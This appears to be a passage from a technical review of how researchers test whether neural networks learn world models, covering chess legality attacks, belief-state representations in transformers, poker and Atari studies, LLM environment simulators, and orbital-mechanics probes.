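The compression score is based on a narrower range of games than it seems. To find pairs of histories, Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and looked for boards that at least two games had reached. Random games seldom share a board after the first ten or so moves, so the pairs probably differed only in their openings. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the network treats two long and very different games alike when they reach the same board.

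In the MIT article, Vafa attributes the gap between the two networks to the variety of random games, which include "even the bad moves championship players wouldn't make". This is plausible, but the synthetic network's much larger training set could also explain the gap.

### Language models and seating puzzles

The third domain in the 2024 study was a puzzle about three people and three seats. Statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" rule out some arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements that remain. Vafa and colleagues gave language models two lists of statements that left the same arrangements and asked, for each list, whether a further statement was possible. A model failed the compression test if its answers for the two lists differed on any of five further statements.

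GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The best compression score in the paper's table was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, although the paper's text puts the maximum below 0.40. The scoring is strict, as it was for Manhattan. If failures were independent, a score of 0.21 would mean that GPT-4 contradicted itself on about 27% of the further statements, since 0.73^5 ≈ 0.21.

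These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier and are not evidence about the models in use today. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the same kind of consistency in more recent models, including GPT-5 and Qwen3.5. It keeps the underlying ordering problem fixed and changes the vocabulary and presentation, so a model that represents the order itself should give the same answers each time. It doesn't use the compression and distinction scores, so its results aren't directly comparable with those from 2024. Its main comparison runs GPT-5 with minimal reasoning effort and Qwen3.5 with its thinking mode off, so the results may not reflect what these models can do with more reasoning.

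### Searching for illegal moves in chess

Compression and distinction depend on random samples and a threshold. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) avoid both by searching for counterexamples. They call a model "sound" if its chosen move is legal after every legal history, so one illegal move disproves soundness.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess networks with 86 million parameters each, using six datasets and four training methods. An attacker then played White against each network, starting from 1,000 openings of ten moves. The attacker always made legal moves and won if the network replied with an illegal one or wrongly declared the game over. They compared five ways of choosing White's moves. The most effective method looked one move ahead and picked the move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal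 reply.

The table shows how often White succeeded against two networks trained with ordinary next-token prediction, one on 10 million random games and the other on 16 million human games. On ordinary test games, about 99.9% of each network's moves were legal.

| How White chooses among legal moves | Random games | Human games, familiar openings | Human games, 60 random opening moves |
|---|---|---|---|
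| The network's own favourite | 17% | 29% | 35% |
| At random | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| The network's least likely move | 52% | 7% | 37% |
| The move that most confuses a board probe | 54% | 6% | 25% |
| The move that most favours an illegal reply | 97% | 39% | 86% |

The network trained on random games had a legal-move rate of 99.86%. If its errors were spread evenly, it would make an illegal move in about 9% of games in which it played 70 moves, but the search made it fail in 97%. Its errors are therefore concentrated in particular kinds of position, which an attacker can find. The network trained on human games looked much safer until the researchers started games with 60 random moves. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that this network normally stays close to familiar play because it predicts good moves as well as legal ones.

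The experiments also give a fairer comparison between random and human data than the two Othello networks did. After ordinary training on 500,000 games, either random or human, the networks made legal moves at almost the same rate (96.3% for random games and 96.4% for human games). White's random moves caused an error in 95% of games against the network trained on random games and in 82% against the network trained on human games. Random data gave no advantage, which suggests the amount of data matters a good deal.

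A successful attack doesn't always show that the network has lost track of the board. The strongest attack on the network trained on 10 million random games produced an illegal move in 44.5% of games and a false ending in 50.2%. Many networks also became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks don't represent the board independently of the length of the game. But when they repeated the experiments with another network design, LLaMA, some networks could still make legal moves past that point, so part of the problem may lie in how the original design encodes a token's position in the sequence.

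They also conclude that in most of these networks, the board a probe reads has no causal role in predicting moves. Their evidence is that choosing moves to confuse the probe was a weak attack, and that training some networks together with a probe hardly reduced their errors, even though the probe read the board almost perfectly. However, the probes read only the last layer, and by then a network may already have used the board to choose its move. Karvonen's edits to similar chess networks changed their moves as expected, which is more direct evidence that such networks use the board. The new result shows that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee legal play, but it doesn't show that the board goes unused.

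### Is consistent behaviour enough?

Vafa and colleagues define success purely by behaviour. A model has recovered a world if, after every valid history, it can produce every valid continuation and no invalid ones. A look-up table of all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses would meet this definition and score perfectly on compression and distinction.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg reject behavioural definitions for this reason and use internal criteria instead. They argue that disputes about world models are about how systems work, and often about whether good performance will continue outside the current test. A lookup table, for example, can't handle any sequence it doesn't contain.

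The objection is weaker for larger worlds. A typical Manhattan intersection offers two legal turns, so a ride of 50 moves from one starting point could take about 2^50, or 10^15, different routes. No network can store them all, so consistent behaviour on new routes would rule out a simple table. But it would not show whether the model has a map or a large collection of accurate local rules. No number of sampled routes can establish that a model behaves correctly after every history, as the definition requires.

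The random-walk network has the opposite problem. It contains a good map but still makes wrong turns. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that neither successful behaviour nor an accurate representation is sufficient evidence on its own. Which one matters more depends on the claim. Testing a network's directions with detours is the right check on whether they stay valid during roadworks, but a claim that the network will cope with untested conditions requires knowing how it produces its answers, because a map or a lookup table could produce the same record of success.

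### What the tests require

All these tests need an exact list of what is valid after each history. Vafa and colleagues name the restriction to finite automata as their main limitation. Balogh and Jelasity's search also works for more complicated rule systems, but it still requires a program that can check whether any move is legal. No such program exists for most of what a general-purpose language model writes about.

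Compression also assumes that each history leads to one definite state. This isn't true of poker, where almost any card could come next. Two histories may therefore allow exactly the same continuations but give them very different probabilities, and a test that only checks whether a continuation is possible would miss the difference.

Testing compression runs into a more basic problem in continuous worlds. Two recordings of a rolling ball almost never end with exactly the same position and speed, so there would be hardly any pairs of histories to test. Vafa and other colleagues later approached this problem with a method called an inductive bias probe.

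## Testing when state is hidden or outcomes are random

In poker and other partially observed worlds, even an ideal network can't determine which possible state is the true one. It should encode the belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states. This changes what researchers should probe for and what counts as a good score.

### A probe with a ceiling

Suppose an opponent in a card game holds a strong hand with probability 0.3 and a weak one otherwise. She bets 80% of the time with a strong hand and 20% of the time with a weak one. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a bet is

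p(strong | bet) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

If she doesn't bet, the probability falls to 0.06/0.62, or about 0.10. If she bets twice, and each bet depends only on her hand, it rises to 0.192/0.22, or about 0.87.

After one bet, the best guess is "strong", which is right about 63% of the time. No probe can do better in the long run, because the network computes its activations from the betting alone. A score of 63% is therefore as good as possible here, although it would be poor for an Othello tile. A much higher score would suggest that the hidden hand had leaked into the input.

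Accuracy can't distinguish a network that encodes a belief of 0.63 in "strong" from one that encodes 0.99. Both favour "strong", so both are right 63% of the time, although the second is badly overconfident. A calibration test would detect this by comparing the second network's probability of 0.99 with the 63% frequency at which "strong" is correct.

Log loss also separates the two. It is the average of −ln(probability given to the true answer), so lower is better. If a model gives "strong" a probability of q after a bet, its expected loss is

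−0.63 × ln(q) − 0.37 × ln(1 − q)

This comes to about 0.66 for q = 0.63 and 1.70 for q = 0.99. Answering 0.5 every time would give 0.69, so the overconfident model does worse than one with no information.

Calibration alone isn't enough, because a model that ignores the betting and always answers 0.3 is perfectly calibrated if 30% of all hands are strong, as they are here. Averaged over all hands, its log loss is 0.61, compared with 0.45 for a model that correctly updates on the betting.

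In this example, even a probe with the best possible log loss may show little about the network, because the probe only has to detect that a bet took place and can learn the number 0.63 from its own training data. A more convincing test needs beliefs that depend on a long history in a way that a simple probe could not compute on its own.

### The shape of beliefs inside a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using data generated by a hidden Markov process, a system that moves at random among hidden states and produces a visible token at each step. Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then produces the token that belongs to its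 new state with probability 0.85 and each other token with probability 0.075.

An ideal observer updates its belief after each token x by the rule

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the list of current probabilities, and each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the chance of moving from one state to another while producing x. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, rescales the result so the probabilities sum to 1.

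If each state starts with a probability of one-third, a single A changes the belief to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A raises the first probability to 0.97. If the second token is B instead, the belief becomes (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), whereas B followed by A gives (0.59, 0.36, 0.05). The belief therefore depends on the order of the tokens as well as how many of each there are.

Each belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For Mess3, the points for all possible histories form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The theory predicts this shape before anyone looks inside a network.

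Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer, the same general design as Othello-GPT and most language models, to predict the next token. They then fitted a linear map from the 64 activations after its last layer to the three probabilities. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of at most two percentage points. The fractal appeared gradually during training. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure could not have produced the fractal by itself.

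The evidence from Mess3 is still open to doubt, because a linear function can recover the belief from perfect next-token predictions. For example, the chance that A comes next is 0.114 + 0.659 × p(first state). A network that predicts Mess3 well must therefore represent the fractal somewhere near its output. By the criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, this representation would not count as "emergent".

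A second process avoids the problem. It produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats this pattern. An observer who joins partway through has to work out where in the pattern the process is. The observer can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later ones. The network represented these states differently. Distances between its representations closely matched distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95) and were much less closely related to distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). No single layer represented the full set of belief states, and Shai and colleagues recovered it only by combining the activations of all the layers.

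This is good evidence that next-token training can produce belief states, including information not needed to predict the next token. But the processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three distinct tokens, and the network's context was at most ten tokens. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the network updates its beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule.

Their theory also helps explain the board-game results. The belief state in a fully observed game is just the board, so a network that represents beliefs should represent the board. But for a realistic game, a list with one probability for every possible board would be far longer than the list of activations. A network would have to compress the list of probabilities, and Shai and colleagues leave open what the compression would keep.

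### What the poker network encodes

Kamel and colleagues tested a more realistic game. They simulated over two million hands of six-player Texas hold'em, played by programs with different styles, some of which bluffed more or called more readily. They then trained an 87-million-parameter network, based on the GPT-2 design, to fill in missing parts of the game records.

A nonlinear probe identified a player's hand rank, such as a pair or three of a kind, about 98% of the time, and a linear probe did so about 80% of the time. The player's own cards and the shared cards determine the rank, so this part of the task is fully observed, like an Othello board. The probes' accuracy therefore provides little evidence about how the network handles hidden cards.

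To test the uncertain part, the researchers masked the opponents' cards and trained a nonlinear probe to predict a player's chance of winning, as estimated by simulation. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with these estimates, so they account for about 35% of the variance (0.59 squared).

Whether 35% is a good score depends on what information the simulations used. If they used only what the player could see, an ideal network could predict the result almost exactly, so 35% is low. If they used the opponents' actual cards, even an ideal network would score below 100%, and 35% means little until someone works out the highest possible score.

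The chance of winning also reduces a belief state to a single number. A player might have the same chance against opponents who probably all hold middling hands as against opponents who probably hold either very good or very bad ones. These situations would lead to different betting, so a network that predicts bets well should distinguish them.

Both kinds of information were easiest to read in the earliest layers. This could mean that the network only stores the visible cards there and the nonlinear probe computes the rest. Kamel and colleagues don't report a comparison with an untrained network, which would help test this explanation. They also don't report any intervention results, although an appendix mentions causal edits as part of their approach. Plots of the activations contain triangles that resemble the shapes Shai and colleagues studied, but Kamel and colleagues leave the question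 of whether these represent beliefs to future work.

The data are also limited because the simulated players never adapt to one another, and hands such as straights and flushes were too rare to probe. The study shows that the network contains information useful for poker, but not that it keeps track of which cards the opponents might hold.

### Adding chance to Atari games

Some reinforcement learning systems have an explicit world-model module, so researchers can compare the uncertainty it predicts with the actual uncertainty. *STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025) tested two of these systems, DreamerV3 and STORM, on four Atari games with added randomness and hidden information. The table shows average scores in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy blocks.

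| Version of Breakout | DreamerV3 | STORM |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.7 | 24.2 |
| A random action replaces 30% of the player's actions | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| A quarter of hits on blocks don't count | 13.8 | 16.4 |
| Ball visible in only part of the space it crosses | 10.7 | 12.1 |
| Left half of the screen hidden 75% of the time | 3.6 | 6.5 |

Each average comes from three training runs, and DreamerV3's standard score varied widely between runs (±41.9). The drops also don't measure the world models directly, because even a perfect player would score lower if random actions replaced nearly a third of its own.

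Scores can also mislead in the other direction. In BankHeist, a game about robbing banks in a series of maze-like cities, DreamerV3's average score rose from 562 to 850 when Barsainyan and colleagues hid the city blocks in 75% of frames, though scores again varied widely between runs. The system had learned to stay near the city gates, rob the banks close by and move on, so it rarely had to deal with the hidden blocks. In Boxing, agents responded to a half-hidden screen by keeping their opponent in the visible half. This is a sensible way to reduce uncertainty, but it means a good score doesn't show how well an agent copes when it can't see.

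The researchers therefore examined the predictions themselves. They repeated one action for 1,000 steps in standard BankHeist and in a version that occasionally teleports the robber to another city. The true variance was about 299 higher with teleporting in the DreamerV3 test and 324 higher in the STORM test. Although both systems had learned in the teleporting version, the variance they predicted rose by only 0.005 and 0.012, respectively.

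In their conclusion, Barsainyan and colleagues describe this as underestimating variance "by 300×", but 300 is the difference between the true and predicted variances, not their ratio. Teleports have a probability of only 0.001 each time one could occur, so a run of 1,000 steps contains only a few. The test is reasonable evidence that these systems neglected one kind of rare, large jump, but weaker evidence about randomness in general.

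The test of hidden information is even less conclusive. In six BankHeist scenarios, the researchers compared prediction errors after a clear view and after an obscured one. Hiding the blocks raised DreamerV3's error by 1.15 on average, with a spread of ±2.46, and lowered STORM's by 3.32 ± 2.86. One scenario accounts for nearly all of DreamerV3's increase. Without it, the average increase would be about 0.17, so the result hardly supports the researchers' claim that DreamerV3 is more brittle when information is missing.

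### Wrong rules or a lost player?

An agent that does badly in a partially observed world may have the wrong rules, lose track of the state, or plan poorly. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) includes a control that helps separate these explanations.

Their system, Pinductor, has a language model write a POMDP as a computer program. Pinductor then tests the program against recorded play, without access to the true hidden states:

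1. It draws many guesses about the starting state.
2. It moves each guess forward using the program and the recorded actions.
3. It gives more weight to guesses whose predicted observations are close to the real ones. The weighted guesses are its belief state.
4. It scores the program by how well these guesses predict the observations, and the language model revises the code.

Six and colleagues used the true states only to check the beliefs afterwards. As an episode went on, the beliefs became more concentrated and put more weight on the true state. On five grid-navigation tasks, Pinductor performed about as well as an earlier method that learns with access to the hidden states. On the easiest version of MineSweeper, both methods won 67% of games.

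Both methods failed on larger MineSweeper boards, where winning takes 30 or 54 safe clicks in a row. But the same planner also failed when the researchers gave it the correct rules. The problem was keeping track of a huge number of possible mine layouts and planning under that uncertainty, so the failure isn't evidence that Pinductor had learned the wrong rules.

A block-stacking task had the opposite result. The planner won 97% of episodes with the correct rules but only 60% with Pinductor's. Without the control run using the correct rules, this failure would have looked much like the previous one. Six and colleagues traced the problem to how the gripper behaves at the end of the row, a single detail that the example games had left unclear.

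The researchers help Pinductor by giving it a description of the task and a list of what a state consists of, such as the agent's position and the object it carries. Its programs also vary a good deal. When the researchers sent the same request fifty times, the language model returned a fully correct program for the block-stacking task 36% of the time.

### Learning an unfamiliar world

AutumnBench tests whether a general-purpose model can learn how a new world works by exploring it. The benchmark, from *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), has 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of growing plants and versions of simple games. Seventeen of the 43 worlds are stochastic.

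A participant first explores a world with no goal or reward and can reset it at any time. A test follows, which is one of three kinds:

- **Prediction.** The participant sees a partly masked sequence and chooses the missing part of the last frame from six options.
- **Change detection.** One of the rules changes during play, and the participant has to report when.
- **Planning.** The participant has to bring part of the grid into a target arrangement.

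These 129 tasks test for a world model in the strong sense, because all of them depend on how the world changes. They don't show what form the model takes inside the participant.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five language models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. The human score was higher in all 43 worlds and on all three kinds of task. All five models date from 2025, so the gap may have narrowed or closed since.

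The human score for each problem is the 80th percentile among the 20 people who attempted it. The researchers chose this percentile because they judged that many low scores reflected a lack of effort. If only 6 of the 20 solved a planning problem, the human score for it would still be full marks. Each model had a single attempt. The comparison shows what attentive people can do, but it exaggerates the gap between the models and the average participant.

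The models did better in the stochastic worlds than in the deterministic ones, while humans scored about the same in both. The two groups contain different worlds, so this doesn't show that randomness helped. A fairer test would add randomness to a world and leave everything else unchanged, as STORI does with its Atari games.

Some of the gap may come from how the models explored. About an eighth of human actions were resets, and another eighth were spent waiting to see what would happen. Resets and waiting together made up less than 7% of each model's actions. People also tended to repeat similar actions before and after a reset, as if checking a hypothesis. In a stochastic world, repetition is the only way to tell a rule from a coincidence. A model that explores badly will fail these tests even if it could represent the world well given better data, so the scores measure both exploration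 and modelling.

### Language models as simulators

A language model can also simulate an agent's environment. The agent sends an action, such as a terminal command, and the model predicts what the real system would return. Developers want these simulators because real systems can be slow, expensive or impossible to copy.

An action can change the state without any visible output. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting report.txt. The terminal may print nothing, but a later attempt to read the file must produce an error. A simulator that correctly predicts the blank response can still fail many steps later if it doesn't track the deletion.

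Researchers therefore need a test that covers whole tasks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, had agents complete tasks inside a simulator and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. Their consistency ratio is

(success rate when replayed) / (success rate when the agent works in the real environment)

A ratio near 1 means working in the simulator lowered the agent's success rate only slightly, if at all. The table shows results for a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, after training on tens of thousands of recorded interactions in each environment. The success rates and ratios are averages over seven agents.

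| Environment | One-step predictions exactly right | Success in the real environment | Success when replayed | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

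The results in the first three environments are good, but they also show that one-step accuracy is a poor guide to success over long runs. The simulator was exactly right less often in TextWorld than in WebShop, but its TextWorld simulations transferred much better. Different wordings can describe the same situation in a text adventure, so an exact-match score counts many harmless differences as errors. In WebShop, the simulator has to invent search results because the history doesn't determine what the shop has in stock. When the researchers started the simulation from real search results, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

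In ALFWorld and SciWorld, where results were strong, the simulator received a full description of the starting state, which can include things hidden from the agent, such as the contents of a closed drawer. It still had to track changes but had much less to infer. In TextWorld it received no complete description, so the ratio of 0.92 there is better evidence that a simulator can cope with missing information.

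Even an imperfect simulator can be useful. A WebShop task ends when the agent checks out, so it can't undo a wrong purchase. Li, Wang and colleagues let agents simulate the checkout first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two such checks, the success rates of all seven agents rose by 1.0 to 15.6 percentage points.

Simulators that rely on prompting alone can fail badly even when agents succeed inside them. Long and colleagues asked a language model to simulate ALFWorld from a description and the interaction history. An agent completed 97% of tasks in this simulation, compared with 93% in the real ALFWorld, but only 3% of its action sequences from the simulation worked when replayed in the real environment.

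The Trace2Env system keeps an explicit record of the current state. It first builds a reference from recorded interactions, covering the available actions, the rules they seem to follow and examples of real responses. At each step, the language model proposes a response and any changes to the state, and a separate program checks both before saving them. If the record doesn't mention something, the system treats it as unknown rather than absent.

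| Environment and simulator | Success in the real environment | Success inside the simulator | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompting alone | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, prompting alone | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

The improvement is large, but remembering the state may not be the main reason. In the failure Long and colleagues present as representative, the agent typed a "put" command, which the real ALFWorld doesn't accept. The prompted simulator treated the command as successful, while Trace2Env rejected it and the agent then found the correct "move" command. That error concerns the rules of the interface, which Trace2Env could learn from its 40 recorded games. Testing a simulator with the reference book but no saved state would show how much each contributes over a long run.

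Long and colleagues did make this comparison for one-step predictions in seven other environments. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulator, prompting alone scored 69.5 out of 100. Adding only the state-tracking machinery raised the score to 70.8, adding only the reference book raised it to 74.4, and adding both raised it to 75.9. Knowledge of the environment mattered more than state tracking here, as one might expect, because the test supplies the true history at every step and errors can't build up.

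The same kind of one-step score shows which software environments are hardest to simulate. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained simulators on more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven kinds of environment, including terminals, phones and web browsers. On 2,170 test cases, the larger simulator averaged 58.7 out of 100, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. A language model compared each prediction with the real response and rated it for accuracy, consistency and other qualities, so 58.7 is an average rating, not the percentage of predictions that were right.

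The marking scheme allows for hidden information. The contents of a file that the agent has already seen must match exactly, but a process number or timestamp only has to be plausible. This is a practical way to avoid penalizing a simulator for details that nobody could predict from the history. The scheme doesn't reward well-calibrated uncertainty, though, because each prediction is a single response without probabilities.

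Software engineering was among the easier environments, with a best score of 68.5. Web search was by far the hardest, and no model scored above 37.8. A program's output mostly follows from code and files that the simulator was given, but search results depend on a vast and changing web outside its input.

Some evidence also suggests that the skill carries over between environments. After the Qwen Team trained a model with reinforcement learning on terminal interactions alone, its scores rose by 14.2 points in the terminal, 11.5 in software engineering, 11.8 in web search and 5.0 in a set of tool-use tasks. This result is broader than one from a network trained and tested on a single board game. But the benchmark supplies the real history before each prediction, so these gains don't show that the model would stay consistent when continuing from its own earlier predictions.

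## Testing when state is continuous

A network can recover an Othello board exactly, but it can only approximate the position of a rolling ball. Suppose a network represents a black disc as 1 and a white disc as 0. If it computes 0.97 for a tile, rounding to the nearest allowed value removes the error, and the next move starts from a correct board. If it computes 0.97 metres for a ball that is really at 0.98, there is no list of allowed values to round to. The error stays in the state and affects every later prediction, so success on a board doesn't automatically carry over to tasks with continuous state.

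### How small errors grow

Suppose each step of a prediction multiplies the existing error by a factor g. An initial error e₀ then becomes

e = e₀ × gⁿ

after n steps. If e₀ is 0.1% of the quantity and g is 1.2, the error is 0.6% after 10 steps, 3.8% after 20 and 24% after 30. It is as large as the quantity itself after about 38 steps, since ln(1000)/ln(1.2) ≈ 37.9.

Measuring the starting state more accurately, so that the initial error is 0.01%, gains only about 13 more steps. If the network also adds a fresh error of 0.1% at every step, always in the same direction, the error reaches 100% after about 29 steps. But errors don't always grow. With g = 0.8, as might happen for a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl, the same fresh errors never add up to more than 0.5%.

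Zidan and colleagues list compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent challenges. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem in transformers trained to predict a planet's orbit. Each network received 50 true positions and generated the next 50 from its own predictions. Without special training, small errors grew until the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. A small nudge to a real planet only moves it onto a similar ellipse, so the growth came from the network and not from the physics. Adding moderate random noise to the input positions during training made the predictions far more stable.

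### Which states does a model treat as the same?

The compression test is of little use in continuous worlds. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the inductive bias probe, which also works with states that are similar but not identical. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize in some ways rather than others when it has little data. The method trains the model further on small new tasks and compares the resulting predictions, whereas the probes in the Othello work read the model's activations.

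The simplest case is an agent on a line of five positions, starting at the first, whose moves are "left", "right" and "stay". The test goes as follows:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the pretrained model on 100 histories, each with the label of its final position.
3. Have it predict the labels of new histories.
4. Return to the original model and repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

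"Right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end at the third position, so a model that generalizes by position should give them the same label every time. "Right" alone ends at the second position, and its label should match theirs only about half the time. Write m(x) for the fine-tuned model's prediction for history x. The two scores are

respecting state = P( m(x) = m(x′) | same state )

distinguishing state = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) | different states )

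Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

For continuous worlds, they measure how close two predictions are on average across the small tasks:

similarity(x, x′) = −average of ( m(x) − m(x′) )²

They compare this with the same measure for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. If the pretrained model generalizes by state, the pairs of histories for which it makes similar predictions should be the same as the oracle's.

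### Accurate orbits and a wrong law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues applied the method to planetary motion. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the coordinates of every body at intervals of a week or six months. They sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token.

The network predicted orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. At 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that a planet stays put. But its mean squared error was about 2,000 times higher at 100 steps than at one, which makes the typical error in position about 44 times larger.

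In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 100 small tasks whose answers were linear functions of this state. The fine-tuned network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The true law is

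F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance at all. When Vafa and colleagues ran the same procedure on an oracle with access to the true state, it recovered Newton's law all five times.

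One objection is that the force depends on the planet's mass, which the coordinates can't reveal because a light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly answered this by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the training data, which in principle supplies the missing factor. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses. The search then returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong, although the force does weaken with distance.

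The strange formulas deserve less weight. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and if the predictions are poor, the best short one may mostly fit the noise in one sample. The results are good evidence that the network's force predictions didn't follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it had learned five different laws.

Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions from five solar systems and the correct force at 10 of 450 points in each, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor. This was a small test of models from 2025, and it used prompts instead of fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

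### The same probe on Othello

On the five-position line, all five types of network that Vafa and colleagues tested made only legal moves, but their probe scores for respecting state ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, with the transformer lowest. In Othello, the networks' top predictions were legal 99.2% to 99.9% of the time, but their probe scores were again middling. The table compares a transformer pretrained on Othello moves with one that started each new task from random weights.

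| Test | From random weights | Pretrained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting state | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Distinguishing state | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does Black have more discs along the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Each task in the last three rows depends only on the board, and pretraining helped with all three, in one case by 20 percentage points. This complicates Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the pretrained networks don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks. Pretraining may have made the board easy to use while also leaving other information in the activations, such as the order of the moves, that can mislead a network fine-tuned on only 100 examples.

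The probe also covered only openings. Vafa and colleagues used 210 of them, each ten moves long and each a reordering of the same moves, so that different histories led to the same board. The scores therefore don't describe the middle or end of a game.

The networks seem to have relied instead on which next moves a board allows. The pretrained transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing two boards when they allowed the same next moves and 0.63 when they didn't. It tended to merge boards that call for the same prediction, as one might expect after training on next moves alone.

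### Kepler instead of Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, a direct reply to the orbital study, Liu and colleagues trace part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts training with a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn which bins are neighbours. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear fit from these lists to the true coordinates explained only about 86% of the coordinates' variation. A network can't calculate a force from distance if it represents positions with that much distortion.

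Liu and colleagues then trained networks on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to keep errors from growing. These networks predicted orbits better than networks trained on binned coordinates, whatever the amount of training data. The information that linear probes could read from a network depended on how many past positions it received.

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
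|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A network given a long history of positions can fit an ellipse and continue along it, which resembles Kepler's description of orbits, but a network given only two positions has to calculate how gravity bends the path, as Newton did. The networks with longer histories made more accurate predictions.

A planet's motion can be described by its Newtonian state or by an ellipse and the planet's place on it. The continuous version of the inductive bias probe depends on which states count as close, and two orbits that are close in one description may be farther apart in the other. This weakens the inference that a model without Newtonian state has no compact model of orbits. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only test for a world model specified in advance.

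The Newtonian result is less surprising than it looks, though. If a is the planet's acceleration and Δt the time between observations, then roughly

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a × (Δt)²

A network that accurately predicts a third position from two has almost calculated the acceleration already, and the force is proportional to the acceleration. By the 2025 criteria for world models, such a representation would hardly count as "emergent". The experiment also gave every orbit the same central mass. In the original study the stars' masses varied, and two positions can't reveal a star's mass, so limiting the network to two positions would have deprived it of information it needed.

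### When the input already contains the state

A probe can also make a network look better than it is. Li and colleagues included a result from the mathematician Floris Takens in their criteria as a warning. Suppose the state of a system consists of n numbers and changes smoothly and deterministically. Someone records only one number at each moment, which seems to lose most of the state. Takens's theorem says that, under mild conditions, a window of 2n + 1 consecutive measurements

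( y_t, y_{t+1}, …, y_{t+2n} )

contains the full state. More precisely, each state corresponds to exactly one window, and the two vary smoothly together.

The state of a swinging pendulum consists of two numbers, its angle and its speed. A single measurement of the angle doesn't show which way the pendulum is moving, but the difference between two measurements gives a good estimate of the speed. The theorem guarantees that five measurements are enough. If a network receives five successive angles and a probe then finds the speed in its activations, the network may only have preserved its input.

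Such a representation wouldn't count as "learned", because a linear probe would do nearly as well on the raw angles. In other systems, the window may contain the state only in a form that a linear probe can't read. A network that makes the state linearly readable has then learned a representation, as Othello-GPT did when it turned moves into disc colours.

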